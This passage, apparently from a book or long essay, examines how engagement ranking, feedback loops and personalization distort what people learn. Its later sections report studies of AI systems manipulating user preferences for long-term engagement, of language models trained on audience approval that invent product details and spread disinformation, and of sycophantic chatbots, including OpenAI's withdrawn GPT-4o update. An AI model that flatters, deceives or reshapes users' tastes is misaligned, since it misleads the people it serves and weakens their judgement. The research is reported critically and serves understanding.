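Suppose that 5 per cent of posts express outrage, and that each of them gets four times as much exposure as a post that doesn't. Outrage then accounts for 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 units of exposure and everything else for 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so outrage makes up 0.20/1.15, or about 17 per cent, of what people see. A reader who treats the feed as a fair sample will think outrage is more than three times as common as it is.

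In general, if p is the true share of some kind of post and a is its exposure relative to other posts:

share of the feed = ap / (ap + 1 − p)

The same fourfold amplification has very different effects depending on how common the content was to begin with:

| True share of posts | Share of the feed | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 3.9 times |
| 5% | 17% | 3.5 times |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 times |
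| 50% | 80% | 1.6 times |

Proportionally, the distortion is greatest for rare content, and PRIME signals were useful partly because they were rare. But the change that matters most to a reader may be further down the table, where a habit with a true share of 20 per cent fills half the feed, and someone might reasonably conclude that it is normal.

These figures describe posts, but readers usually want to know about people, and a few very active posters can make the error much larger. Suppose 1,000 users write a total of 2,000 posts a day. Ten of them are furious and write ten outraged posts each, while the other 990 write no outraged posts. Outrage makes up 5 per cent of posts, as before, and 17 per cent of the feed after amplification, but only 1 per cent of users wrote any of it. A reader who concludes from the feed that about one in six users is furious overestimates the proportion by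 a factor of seventeen.

A chronological feed would remove the amplification, but the ten prolific users would still take up 5 per cent of the feed. It is at best a fair sample of posts, so someone who posts ten times a day appears ten times as often as someone who posts once. Showing each author equally often would correct this but still leave out people who never post, who probably differ from those who do. According to a research summary Brady shared on Bluesky in 2025, the most partisan users, who love their own party and despise the other, are more likely to post about politics.

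### Four studies on a simulated platform

The arithmetic shows what would happen if people took their feeds at face value. Brady and his colleagues tested whether people do this in four studies, reported in *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*. On a real platform, ranking, news events and users' posting habits all change together, and nobody outside the company knows what the feed would have contained without the algorithm. A simulated social network lets researchers change only the ranking and compare participants' impressions with a known pool of posts.

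The ranking algorithms weighted both passive and active engagement. Passive engagement generally means reading or lingering on a post, and active engagement means visible reactions such as liking or sharing. The studies tracked IME content in political posts, meaning posts that were moral, emotional or aligned with the participant's own group, so they did not test the prestige part of the PRIME account.

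The results form a chain:

1. Engagement-based ranking systematically amplified IME content, so it took up more of the feed than its share of the available posts.
2. This overrepresentation led participants to overestimate how commonly people post such content.
3. The inflated estimates mediated participants' intentions to post more IME content themselves. In other words, a statistical model attributed at least part of the feed's effect on intentions to what people had come to believe was normal.

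The evidence for the third link is weaker than for the other two because experimenters can assign people a feed but can't directly assign them a belief about what is normal. Someone who reads many angry posts may come to think that anger is common and also become angry, and researchers using a mediation model can mistake the effect of the anger for the effect of the belief. A cleaner test would be to show everyone the same feed, tell half of them how common such posts really are, and check whether that changes their intentions.

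The bridging algorithm in these studies reduced IME content in the feed. The formula above shows how this could lead participants to underestimate how common some of that content is. If outraged posts are 5 per cent of all posts but get a quarter of the exposure of other posts, they make up only 1.3 per cent of the feed. A reader who assumes the feed is representative would then underestimate outrage by a slightly larger factor than they would overestimate it if outraged posts got four times the exposure.

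It is debatable whether underestimating hostility matters as much as overestimating it, which may make people hostile rather than only naive. But naivety can also do harm. If a minority group is widely abused, its neighbours are less likely to help when their feeds make the abuse look rare. The paper says only that bridging does not "straightforwardly promote more accurate social learning", which seems right.

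These misperceptions concern what people post, not what they approve of. A reader can correctly believe that insults are common on a platform but wrongly believe that most users are fine with them. In the Bluesky experiment, participants also misjudged what others approve of. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that the experiment's engagement-based feed also led users to overestimate partisan animosity.

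### Learning from a personalized sample

Political posts evoke loyalties and memories, so it is hard to tell how much of a reader's error comes from the selection of posts and how much from prior opinions. Ohio State University's *How personalized algorithms lead to a distorted view of reality* (2025) reports on an experiment that avoided politics by having participants learn to sort imaginary, crystal-like aliens into eight categories.

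Each alien had six features, including its brightness, its curvature and the radius of a circle. Participants clicked on grey boxes to reveal the features. The learning phase lasted 128 trials. A control group saw a balanced selection of aliens and had to open every box. A second group chose which categories to study. Three further groups saw aliens that an algorithm had selected for them, and in one of these groups the software also uncovered the features in order, starting with those the person had opened most often.

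Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner, in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, modelled the algorithm on one that YouTube engineers described in 2016. YouTube's version looked for videos that a user was likely to watch. The experimental version looked for aliens whose boxes the participant was likely to open, and it worked in three steps:

1. For each feature, the software estimated the chance that this participant would open its box, as (1 + times opened)/(2 + trials so far). Everyone started at one half, and someone who had opened the brightness box in eight of ten trials stood at 9/12, or 75 per cent.
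2. A formula fitted to data from the self-directed group combined these estimates with the features of each of 32 aliens, to predict how many boxes the participant would open.
3. The software kept the 12 aliens with the highest predictions and drew the next one from among them by a weighted lottery.

In the main analysis, 109 of the 120 people in the personalized groups never saw at least one of the eight categories, although nothing in this procedure was designed to hide one. The personalized groups also opened fewer boxes than the other groups. The self-directed learners spread their attention across the categories almost evenly, so free choice alone did not cause the narrowing.

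All participants then sorted new aliens and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The personalized groups confused the categories more than the control group did. When they met an alien from a category they had never seen, they usually assigned it to one they knew, often with high confidence, even though they could have picked an unfamiliar label. An earlier conference abstract by Bahg, Day and colleagues, *The effects of personalization on category learning* (2022), offers an explanation based on a computer model of the learners. If people assume that what they haven't looked at resembles what they have, an unfamiliar alien will seem familiar.

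The statistical evidence is moderate. According to Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, the researchers recruited 343 people and analysed data from 200. Each group had only 20 people for each of two ways of arranging the categories. Bahg and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For confusion between categories, these favoured a distortion in the personalized groups by ratios from about 4:1 to 30:1. The results for accuracy were weaker, and were indecisive for one of the two arrangements. There was no reliable difference on a separate task, in which people judged whether two aliens belonged together. A third arrangement, described in the supplement, proved too hard for everybody, including the control group, and the personalized groups did no worse on it than the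 others.

The control group saw a different selection of aliens from the personalized groups, and its members also had to open every box. The self-directed group helps check whether this second difference mattered, because its members could leave boxes closed, and there was no evidence that they learned the categories less well than the control group.

Bahg and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial task, which used aliens, leaves out the meaning and emotion of real content. Still, the experiment shows, as the studies of political posts could not, that a selection with no moral or emotional content can leave people with a distorted picture and no sense that anything is missing. Someone whose feed contains only two kinds of evangelical Christian, for example, might confidently mistake a third kind for one of them. Bahg and colleagues warn of "stereotypical thinking". Brandon Turner,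 one of the paper's authors, said in a statement quoted in The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms Are Quietly Changing How Your Brain Learns, New Study Warns* that "consuming similar content is often not aligned with learning".

### Whether people discount what they see

Some people surely allow for how much anger there is on social media, and can read an angry feed and still have a fair idea of their neighbours. The simulated platform may also exaggerate the problem, because its participants had little to go on besides the feed, whereas people in ordinary life have colleagues and relatives to compare it with.

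Discounting accurately is difficult, though, because it requires knowing how much the ranking amplifies each kind of content. A reader who sees 17 per cent outraged posts and knows that they get four times the usual exposure can calculate the true share of 5 per cent. One who thinks they get twice the exposure will arrive at 9.5 per cent, nearly double the true share. If a reader used to correcting for fourfold amplification does the same on a chronological feed where 5 per cent of posts are outraged, they will estimate 1.3 per cent. The right correction differs between platforms and between kinds of content, and it changes whenever a company adjusts its weights.

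People also seem to be poor judges of when they need to correct for a distorted feed. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, first voted on 72 short argumentative posts about six political and social topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics before and after reading a feed of three posts, chosen by one of five rankings. A personalized engagement ranking, which showed people posts their own political side had approved of, left them with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any of the others. Yet they rated its posts as more insightful, and a reader who finds a feed insightful has little reason to discount it. The experiment measured beliefs about issues such as religion and the regulation of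 social media, so it doesn't show how well people judge each other.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a similar blind spot. Participants who worked with several algorithms said that an accurate one had influenced them more than a biased one. In fact, the biased algorithm had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. The result suggests that people can absorb a bias without noticing its influence, although these algorithms were not social media feeds.

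The best evidence that people don't fully discount amplified content comes from real users on Bluesky. Those with the engagement-based feed judged norms less accurately, even though they could compare the feed with their own lives.

Another objection is that the simulated studies measured intentions to post rather than actual posting. Someone who tells a researcher that they would post an angry comment risks nothing, but if they post it from a real account, their employer might read it. Many people rarely post anything, and a slightly stronger intention may never turn into a post. The 2022 browser-extension experiment did measure behaviour, and people who saw fewer toxic posts went on to write less toxic ones. However, it can't show whether their beliefs about what was normal had changed, because they may just have had fewer insults to answer.

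## How feedback between users and algorithms makes the gap grow

If people who see fewer toxic posts also write less toxic ones, then what a feed shows affects which posts are available to show later. Users' clicks also retrain the algorithm, completing the feedback loop in Lerman's account. The mismatch between the algorithm and social goals can grow this way even if the company never changes the algorithm's objective, though it can also stop growing after one or two rounds of feedback.

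### Two turns of the loop

Suppose Nadia's feed has 100 posts a day, half of them local news and half political quarrels. She clicks on 12 per cent of the quarrels and 8 per cent of the news, but if asked, she would say that quarrels should fill a quarter of the feed. The software gives each topic the same share of tomorrow's feed as it had of today's clicks.

| | Quarrels in the feed | Clicks on quarrels | Clicks on news | Excess over what she says she wants |
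|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 6 | 4 | 25 points |
| After one turn | 60% | 7.2 | 3.2 | 35 points |
| After two turns | 69% | 8.3 | 2.5 | 44 points |

After ten turns, quarrels would fill 98 per cent of the feed, although Nadia's tastes have not changed. The software counts her clicks without adjusting for how often it showed her each topic, so the counts reflect its own choices as well as her tastes. If it divided clicks by displays, it would get the same click rates, 12 and 8 per cent, every day. Splitting the feed in that proportion would keep quarrels at 60 per cent.

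Predicting engagement post by post avoids this crude error. But a ranking that always put the posts most likely to get engagement first would fill Nadia's feed with quarrels on the first day, so the mismatch would be large without any drift.

On a real platform, four things can change as the loop turns:

- **The model.** In the example, only the software's picture of Nadia changed. Erasing her click history would take her back to half and half.
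- **The user's preferences.** If weeks of quarrels raised her click rate on them to 15 per cent, erasing her history would help only until the software learned the new rate.
- **What creators produce.** Authors who notice that quarrels travel further may write more of them. Nadia could then open a new account and still see more quarrels than before.
- **Who follows whom.** If she follows three quarrelsome columnists, they will appear in her chronological feed too. Researchers have found lasting changes in followed accounts on X.

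A company can undo a change in its model overnight, but it can't do the same for the other three.

### How early luck becomes lasting popularity

Feedback also arises among users when software shows them what earlier users chose. The Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model of this. Two equally good items, A and B, start with one vote each. Every new vote goes to A with a probability equal to A's current share of the votes, and otherwise to B.

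A and B are equally likely to win the first vote. If A wins it, A has two votes out of three, so its chance of winning the next is 2/3. The chance that A wins both is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that B wins both is also 1/3, so the chance that each wins one is 1/3. After three votes, A may have won none, one, two or all of them, and each result has a chance of 1/4.

The pattern continues because the order of the votes doesn't affect their probability. Any particular sequence of n votes in which A wins k has this probability:

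k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

There are n! / (k! (n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying this number by the probability of each sequence gives 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. In the long run, A's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In one run out of five, one of the two items ends up with at least 90 per cent of the votes. If 1,000 people had instead voted by tossing coins, A's share would almost always lie between 47 and 53 per cent.

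In the basic urn, though, the share eventually settles at a level that early luck largely determines. After 1,000 votes, one more moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A head start also doesn't grow on average. If A begins with two votes and B with one, A's expected share stays at two thirds. Lerman writes that feedback turns even small initial biases, such as those based on gender or group membership, into large inequalities between groups. For a head start to grow on average, the feedback must be stronger than in the basic urn.

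If an item's chance of getting the next vote is proportional to the square of its votes, rather than to the votes themselves, an item leading by two votes to one gets the next vote with a probability of 4/5 instead of 2/3. At three to one, the probability is 9/10. Eventually one item gets all further votes. In about 54 per cent of runs, the item that wins the first vote also wins every later one.

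Voters who ignore the count have the opposite effect. If one voter in ten follows their own taste, and 60 per cent of these voters prefer A, then A's share will eventually approach 60 per cent wherever it starts. But the total number of votes has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the remaining distance, and most posts would be forgotten long before that happened.

### The MusicLab experiment

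In ordinary life, nobody can rerun a song's history to see whether it would become a hit again. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported an experiment that addressed this problem. On a website called MusicLab, 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

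The site randomly assigned some participants to an independent condition, in which they saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the independent condition as the measure of its quality, so quality here means appeal to these participants, not artistic merit.

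The experiment had two versions. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger when the site sorted the songs by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Lerman's summary, that quality poorly predicted popularity, therefore fits songs of middling quality best, although the exact share of downloads was hardest to predict for the best songs.

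Because the first version shuffled the songs, it shows that download counts alone can make popularity diverge from quality. In the second, people may have picked the top song because others liked it or just because it was at the top. Feeds often combine these two influences. But MusicLab had no software that learned about individuals, and its participants could take part only once. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have marketing and critics.

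A later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the songs' popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. This suggests that a platform, or someone with enough fake accounts, could make a song popular by making it look popular already.

### When it pays to change the user

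In both the urn and MusicLab, the items compete for people whose tastes stay the same. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) considers systems that can gain by changing those tastes. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content suits them or because people who hold them engage more. A system that optimizes engagement over a long period has an incentive to move users towards the easier ones.

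Suppose a man watches ten minutes of gardening videos a day. If his feed shows him political quarrels instead, he watches only six minutes a day for the first five days, but then acquires a taste for them and watches fifteen minutes a day. Over 30 days, he would watch 300 minutes of gardening or 5 × 6 + 25 × 15 = 405 minutes of quarrels. A system that maximizes today's viewing will keep showing him gardening, but one that maximizes the month's viewing will switch to quarrels and change his tastes, even though nobody instructed it to change them.

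Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle, and users engaged more with items that pointed the same way. Users in some parts of the circle chose more predictably, so higher engagement was possible there. One system maximized immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to maximize engagement over the whole run. The researchers then calculated how much the same users would have valued the chosen items if their tastes had stayed the same or had developed under random recommendations.

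| System | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, but its selections had almost no value when judged by the users' original tastes. The short-term system pushed tastes in the same direction less strongly, so a short-term focus does not fully prevent the shift. The penalized system did well on the two measures of value, as expected, because the researchers had built those measures into its objective. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but in their own figures it is about 30 per cent, which leaves the penalized system with less engagement than the short-term one. A loss of that size would matter to a company that earns money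 from viewing time.

These results show that the incentive can exist, but they don't show that real platforms act on it. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which a system could do better by changing users' preferences, and they note that real settings may differ. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

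*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) puts the problem in a general form. The usual mathematical model of an AI system's decisions contains a fixed reward function, which says how good each outcome is. In the paper's version, the reward depends on a quantity θ that represents the person's current preferences, and each action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ:

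T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings. The system should leave the gardener alone if we judge by his original tastes, but it should change them if we judge by the tastes he ends up with. He might even say afterward that he was glad it changed them.

### Changed tastes or newly revealed ones

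People can only choose from what they are shown. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a user's chance of picking a kind of item depends on both how much the user values it and how common it is in the list. So if the gardener's feed fills with quarrels, he may start clicking on them even if his tastes haven't changed.

Suppose a user gives quarrels twice the weight of gardening videos. If quarrels make up 20 per cent of the list, they will be 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or a third, of the user's choices. If they make up 60 per cent, they will be 1.2/(1.2 + 0.4), or three quarters. A researcher who looked only at the choices would see a large change, even though the user's tastes had stayed the same.

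Offering the same list before and after would correct for this, but it is harder to tell whether a feed created an interest or exposed the user to something she would have come to like anyway. For example, a woman who had never seen a woodworking video until her feed showed her one might now watch them every evening. An experimenter could show a randomly chosen group woodworking videos for a month, then offer the same list to them and to a control group. If the first group chose more woodworking, the month must have affected them, but perhaps only because they learned that such videos exist. Giving the control group a short sample first would help separate this effect from a change in taste. It still wouldn't show what someone's lasting preference is, and Carroll and colleagues concede that their model infers preferences only from momentary choices.

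Lerman cites evidence that recommendation algorithms on short-video platforms show more content about extreme dieting to users at risk of eating disorders. She proposes that idealized images provoke envy, which leads users to engage, which brings them more such images. But an algorithm could also show these users more such content by responding to an existing vulnerability without deepening it. This distinction may matter more for the theory than for the users, because dieting videos can harm someone with anorexia even if their interest in dieting came first.

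### Bias that passes between people and AI

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot followed a bias from people to an AI system and back in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

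The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65 per cent of new sets. The network had little or no bias of its own, since it was 96 per cent accurate when trained on correct answers. Noise in the human answers probably caused the larger bias. If a coin comes up heads 53 per cent of the time and nothing else helps predict it, the most accurate strategy is to say "heads" every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random answers with the same three-point bias, and it called every set "more sad". When they added a three-point bias to otherwise correct answers, the network's bias stayed at three points.

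A new group of 50 people then did the task alongside the biased network. On each trial, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. With it, they gave "more sad" as their first answer 56.3 per cent of the time on average, rising to 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's response to the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying individual answers.

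The bias did not grow when people took the network's place in the chain, partly because people trusted each other less than they trusted the AI. They changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the network but in only 11 per cent of disagreements with another person. Presenting the network's answers as a person's lowered the rate from 33 to 17 per cent, and presenting a person's answers as an AI's raised it from 11 to 32 per cent.

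The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85 per cent of the time. Participants looked at six faces of different races and genders and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man in 32 per cent of trials before seeing the generated images and 38 per cent afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

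Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but in the face experiment they ran it only once and did not train a second network on the third group's answers. They also did not test how long the effect lasted. The loop can also make people more accurate, as it did when they worked with an accurate algorithm.

### Adapting to what the algorithm can see

Unlike the people in the face experiment, who had nothing to gain from the network's answers, creators gain from a feed's choices. They can respond by making better posts or by improving only the features that the algorithm rewards. *The impact of transparency and imitation over complex networks in strategic classification* (Barsotti and Santos, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a similar choice that bank customers face.

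Each of 1,000 simulated applicants has a real income and a declared income. The bank sees only the declared income and approves everyone above a threshold, but real income determines who can repay. Rejected applicants may raise their real income or just declare a higher one, which is easier but risks detection. Each applicant's response is weighted 70 per cent towards what would serve them best and 30 per cent towards what rejected neighbours in their social network are doing.

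The bank ends up approving people who cannot repay, almost all of whom it had correctly rejected before. If applicants copy their most extreme neighbour, more connections make this worse. Better detection reduces these mistaken approvals.

Hiding the rule helps less reliably. Without imitation, vaguer information about the threshold leads to fewer wrong approvals. But when well-connected applicants copy their neighbours' average response, a little vagueness leads to more wrong approvals. If everyone knows the exact threshold, they aim for it, and the poorest applicants fall short because they copy neighbours who needed to change less. With some uncertainty, many people aim higher than necessary, and copying them helps others reach the threshold. Companies that keep their ranking rules vague to prevent gaming might see a similar effect, though a bank's single threshold is much simpler than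 a feed's ranking system.

Barsotti and Santos also report that effort spent on faking was always higher than effort spent on real improvement. This is weaker evidence than the wrong approvals, because their measure of faking counts the whole change in declared income, including any honest part, so it can never be lower than the measure of improvement. The model covers only one round of adaptation and does not let the bank change its rule in response, so it can't show whether feedback would make the problem grow.

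### When a loop settles

Whether a loop settles depends on how much of each change it passes on. Suppose that a change in ranking adds 10 percentage points of outrage to a feed. Readers respond by writing more of it, which adds another 5 points, and that adds another 2.5. The additions shrink, and the total approaches 20 points. If g is the fraction that each turn passes on, then:

total change = first change / (1 − g)

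With g at 0.8, the same 10 points would grow to 50. If g is 1 or more, the change keeps growing until something else stops it, such as readers getting bored or leaving. Lerman cites models in which hostility towards the other side is enough on its own to polarize a population. A loop that settles can still be harmful, since Nadia's corrected feed would settle at 60 per cent quarrels when she wanted 25.

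In the face experiment, bias grew from about three points in the first group to about six in the third, so g was roughly 2 for a single pass. g probably couldn't stay that high for long, because people could still see the faces and check the network against them. Participants who worked alone lost most of their bias with practice. Someone judging the mood of a whole country from a feed has much less to check the feed against.

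Software can also narrow a feed by dropping topics too early. If a user would click on one woodworking video in five, there is a 51 per cent chance that they will ignore the first three. If the system then drops the topic, it collects no more data that could correct the mistake. Engineers therefore make recommenders explore by showing some items whose appeal is uncertain and learning from the response.

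*Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app, which suggests that such a system can broaden what people read. In January 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 2.1 million users to receive articles chosen by an algorithm or articles shared by their contacts, with or without the contacts' names. The algorithm was designed to increase clicks, likes and continued use, and it balanced familiar interests against exploration. The researchers sorted articles into 60 topics and counted an article as new if the user had not clicked on anything about its topic in the previous month.

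The algorithm showed people about 1.3 per cent fewer new topics than their contacts did. Yet the articles people clicked on were about 2.8 per cent more likely to be on a new topic than when contacts chose the articles and no names were attached. Adding the names also increased the novelty of what people clicked on, but only by about 0.7 per cent. The algorithm therefore led people to read about a wider range of topics even though it showed them a narrower one, presumably because it was better at predicting which unfamiliar articles would interest them. Users themselves preferred familiar topics, and their odds of clicking on an article were about half as high if its topic was new.

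Huang and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the idea that algorithms inherently create "filter bubbles", in which people see only more of what they already like. The evidence does count against the claim that optimizing engagement must narrow what people engage with. However, the effects are small, and two of the three researchers were affiliated with Tencent, WeChat's owner. Users had clicked on an average of only 12.5 articles in the previous month, so many of the topics counted as new may have been old interests. The experiment lasted two weeks, too short to show whether readers using the algorithm would have kept broadening their reading or drifted back to familiar topics.

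## Language models and AI agents as sources, authors and participants

A feed algorithm such as WeChat's can only choose among things that somebody has already posted, whereas a language model can write new material. People now use language models to write adverts, answer questions and post on their behalf. If a developer trains a language model on people's approval, it can learn to produce whatever wins approval, including invented facts.

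### Training on an audience's approval

An advert should tell buyers what a product is, a campaign statement should tell voters what a candidate stands for, and a post about a news story should tell readers what happened. But the people who commission them mostly want sales, votes and attention. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a language model learns from an audience's choices.

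They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks. For sales, the procedure went like this:

1. The model read the description of a real product from Amazon, reasoned about it in writing and wrote a sales pitch. It did this twice for each product.
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different biographies. Each simulated customer commented on the two pitches and chose one.
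3. El and Zou trained the first model to reproduce the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. They discarded the other pitch.
4. In a second version of the training, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.
5. The trained and untrained models both wrote pitches for 1,024 new products. The simulated customers chose between them, and GPT-4o checked each pitch against the product description.

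The election task started from candidates' biographies and the social media task from news articles. The instructions told the models to stay truthful. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task and model | Win rate of the trained model | False or misleading texts before training | After training |
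|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The false details were often small. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material, while the trained model's pitch described it as soft silicone, a detail missing from the product description. A post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave the death toll as 80 instead of the article's "at least 78". The training rewarded the majority's choice rather than false claims as such, and customers who saw only the two pitches could not know what the case was made of.

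A model might make up what a product is made of because it lacks that information, or it might contradict information it has. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) similarly distinguishes hallucination from deception as sources of fabrication. Both mislead buyers, but a fuller product description would probably help more with the first problem than the second.

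The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the "sales" are choices between two pitches. The abstract's election figures also combine results from different models. The largest figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in social media disinformation, comes from the same model and method as the 7.5-point gain in engagement reported beside it. About 49 posts in 1,024 contained disinformation, up from 17. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell by 29 per cent.

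### What a simulated audience misses

The results also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city. Training still made the models more popular. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 per cent on average and populist rhetoric in elections by 19 per cent. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell by about 6 per cent. Training on approval can therefore produce deception, but the amount depends on what the audience likes.

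El and Zou also tested the trained Llama model on people. In 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, participants said its product description would make them more likely to buy than the untrained model's. The result is very close to the simulated win rate and supports the simulation for sales, though not for elections or social media. However, the participants did not spend any money. A real buyer who expected silicone can return the case and write an angry review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize false claims in this way. Voters have fewer opportunities to do so, since they may not discover that a claim was false until after the election.

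The paper warns of a "race to the bottom", in which competition pushes every firm towards deception. The experiment did not simulate such a race, because rivals could not retrain their own models in response to the trained one. The experiment shows that optimizing for approval can create a mismatch, but not that the mismatch would keep growing.

### Chatbots that flatter their users

People often ask for advice because they want a view other than their own. A chatbot that always agrees with them cannot provide one. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much.

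On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

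OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. It had no specific test for flattery, and the user trial was a poor substitute because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal: if people like flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on both.

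The problem extended beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of these cases.

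*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a test from earlier research that does not depend on Reddit's verdicts. In it, 11 models responded to moral conflicts presented from either side's point of view. In 48 per cent of cases, they affirmed whichever side the user took, regardless of which side was right.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on the effects of flattery with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Some got a version that endorsed their actions, and the others got one that disapproved. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent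 apologized or admitted fault after the critical advice, compared with 50 per cent after the flattering advice.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so criticism may have caused some of this difference by making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read neutral answers as approval. The experiments also can't show what happens after months of such conversations, or whether people act on their stated intentions.

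Flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. They may therefore worsen the user's understanding of someone they know, much as Brady argues that a feed can worsen people's understanding of a whole group. Yet participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to consult the same adviser again. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, return visits carry some information about value, but flattery can make that information less reliable because it affects the user's considered judgement as well as their impulses.

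### Where the flattery comes from

Developers often improve a language model by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is better. A second model learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. An obvious explanation for flattery by language models is that people choose the answer that agrees with them.

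*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only weak support for this. The researchers, who work at Meta, used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three collections of human choices endorsed the user's claims. The share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference appeared where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

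The datasets behind these averages differ widely. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which gathers choices from people in five countries to study diverse values. Whose preferences a company collects, and how it collects them, therefore affect how much flattery the model learns.

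Even a weak overall preference can have a strong effect on training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that flattery increases when flattering answers are overrepresented among the answers with the highest rewards. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 30 of them flattering, and five of the flattering ones are among the ten that score highest. If developers train the model to imitate those ten, its rate of flattery will rise from 30 per cent towards 50. This can happen even if the other 25 flattering answers score so badly that the average flattering answer scores lower than the average honest one.

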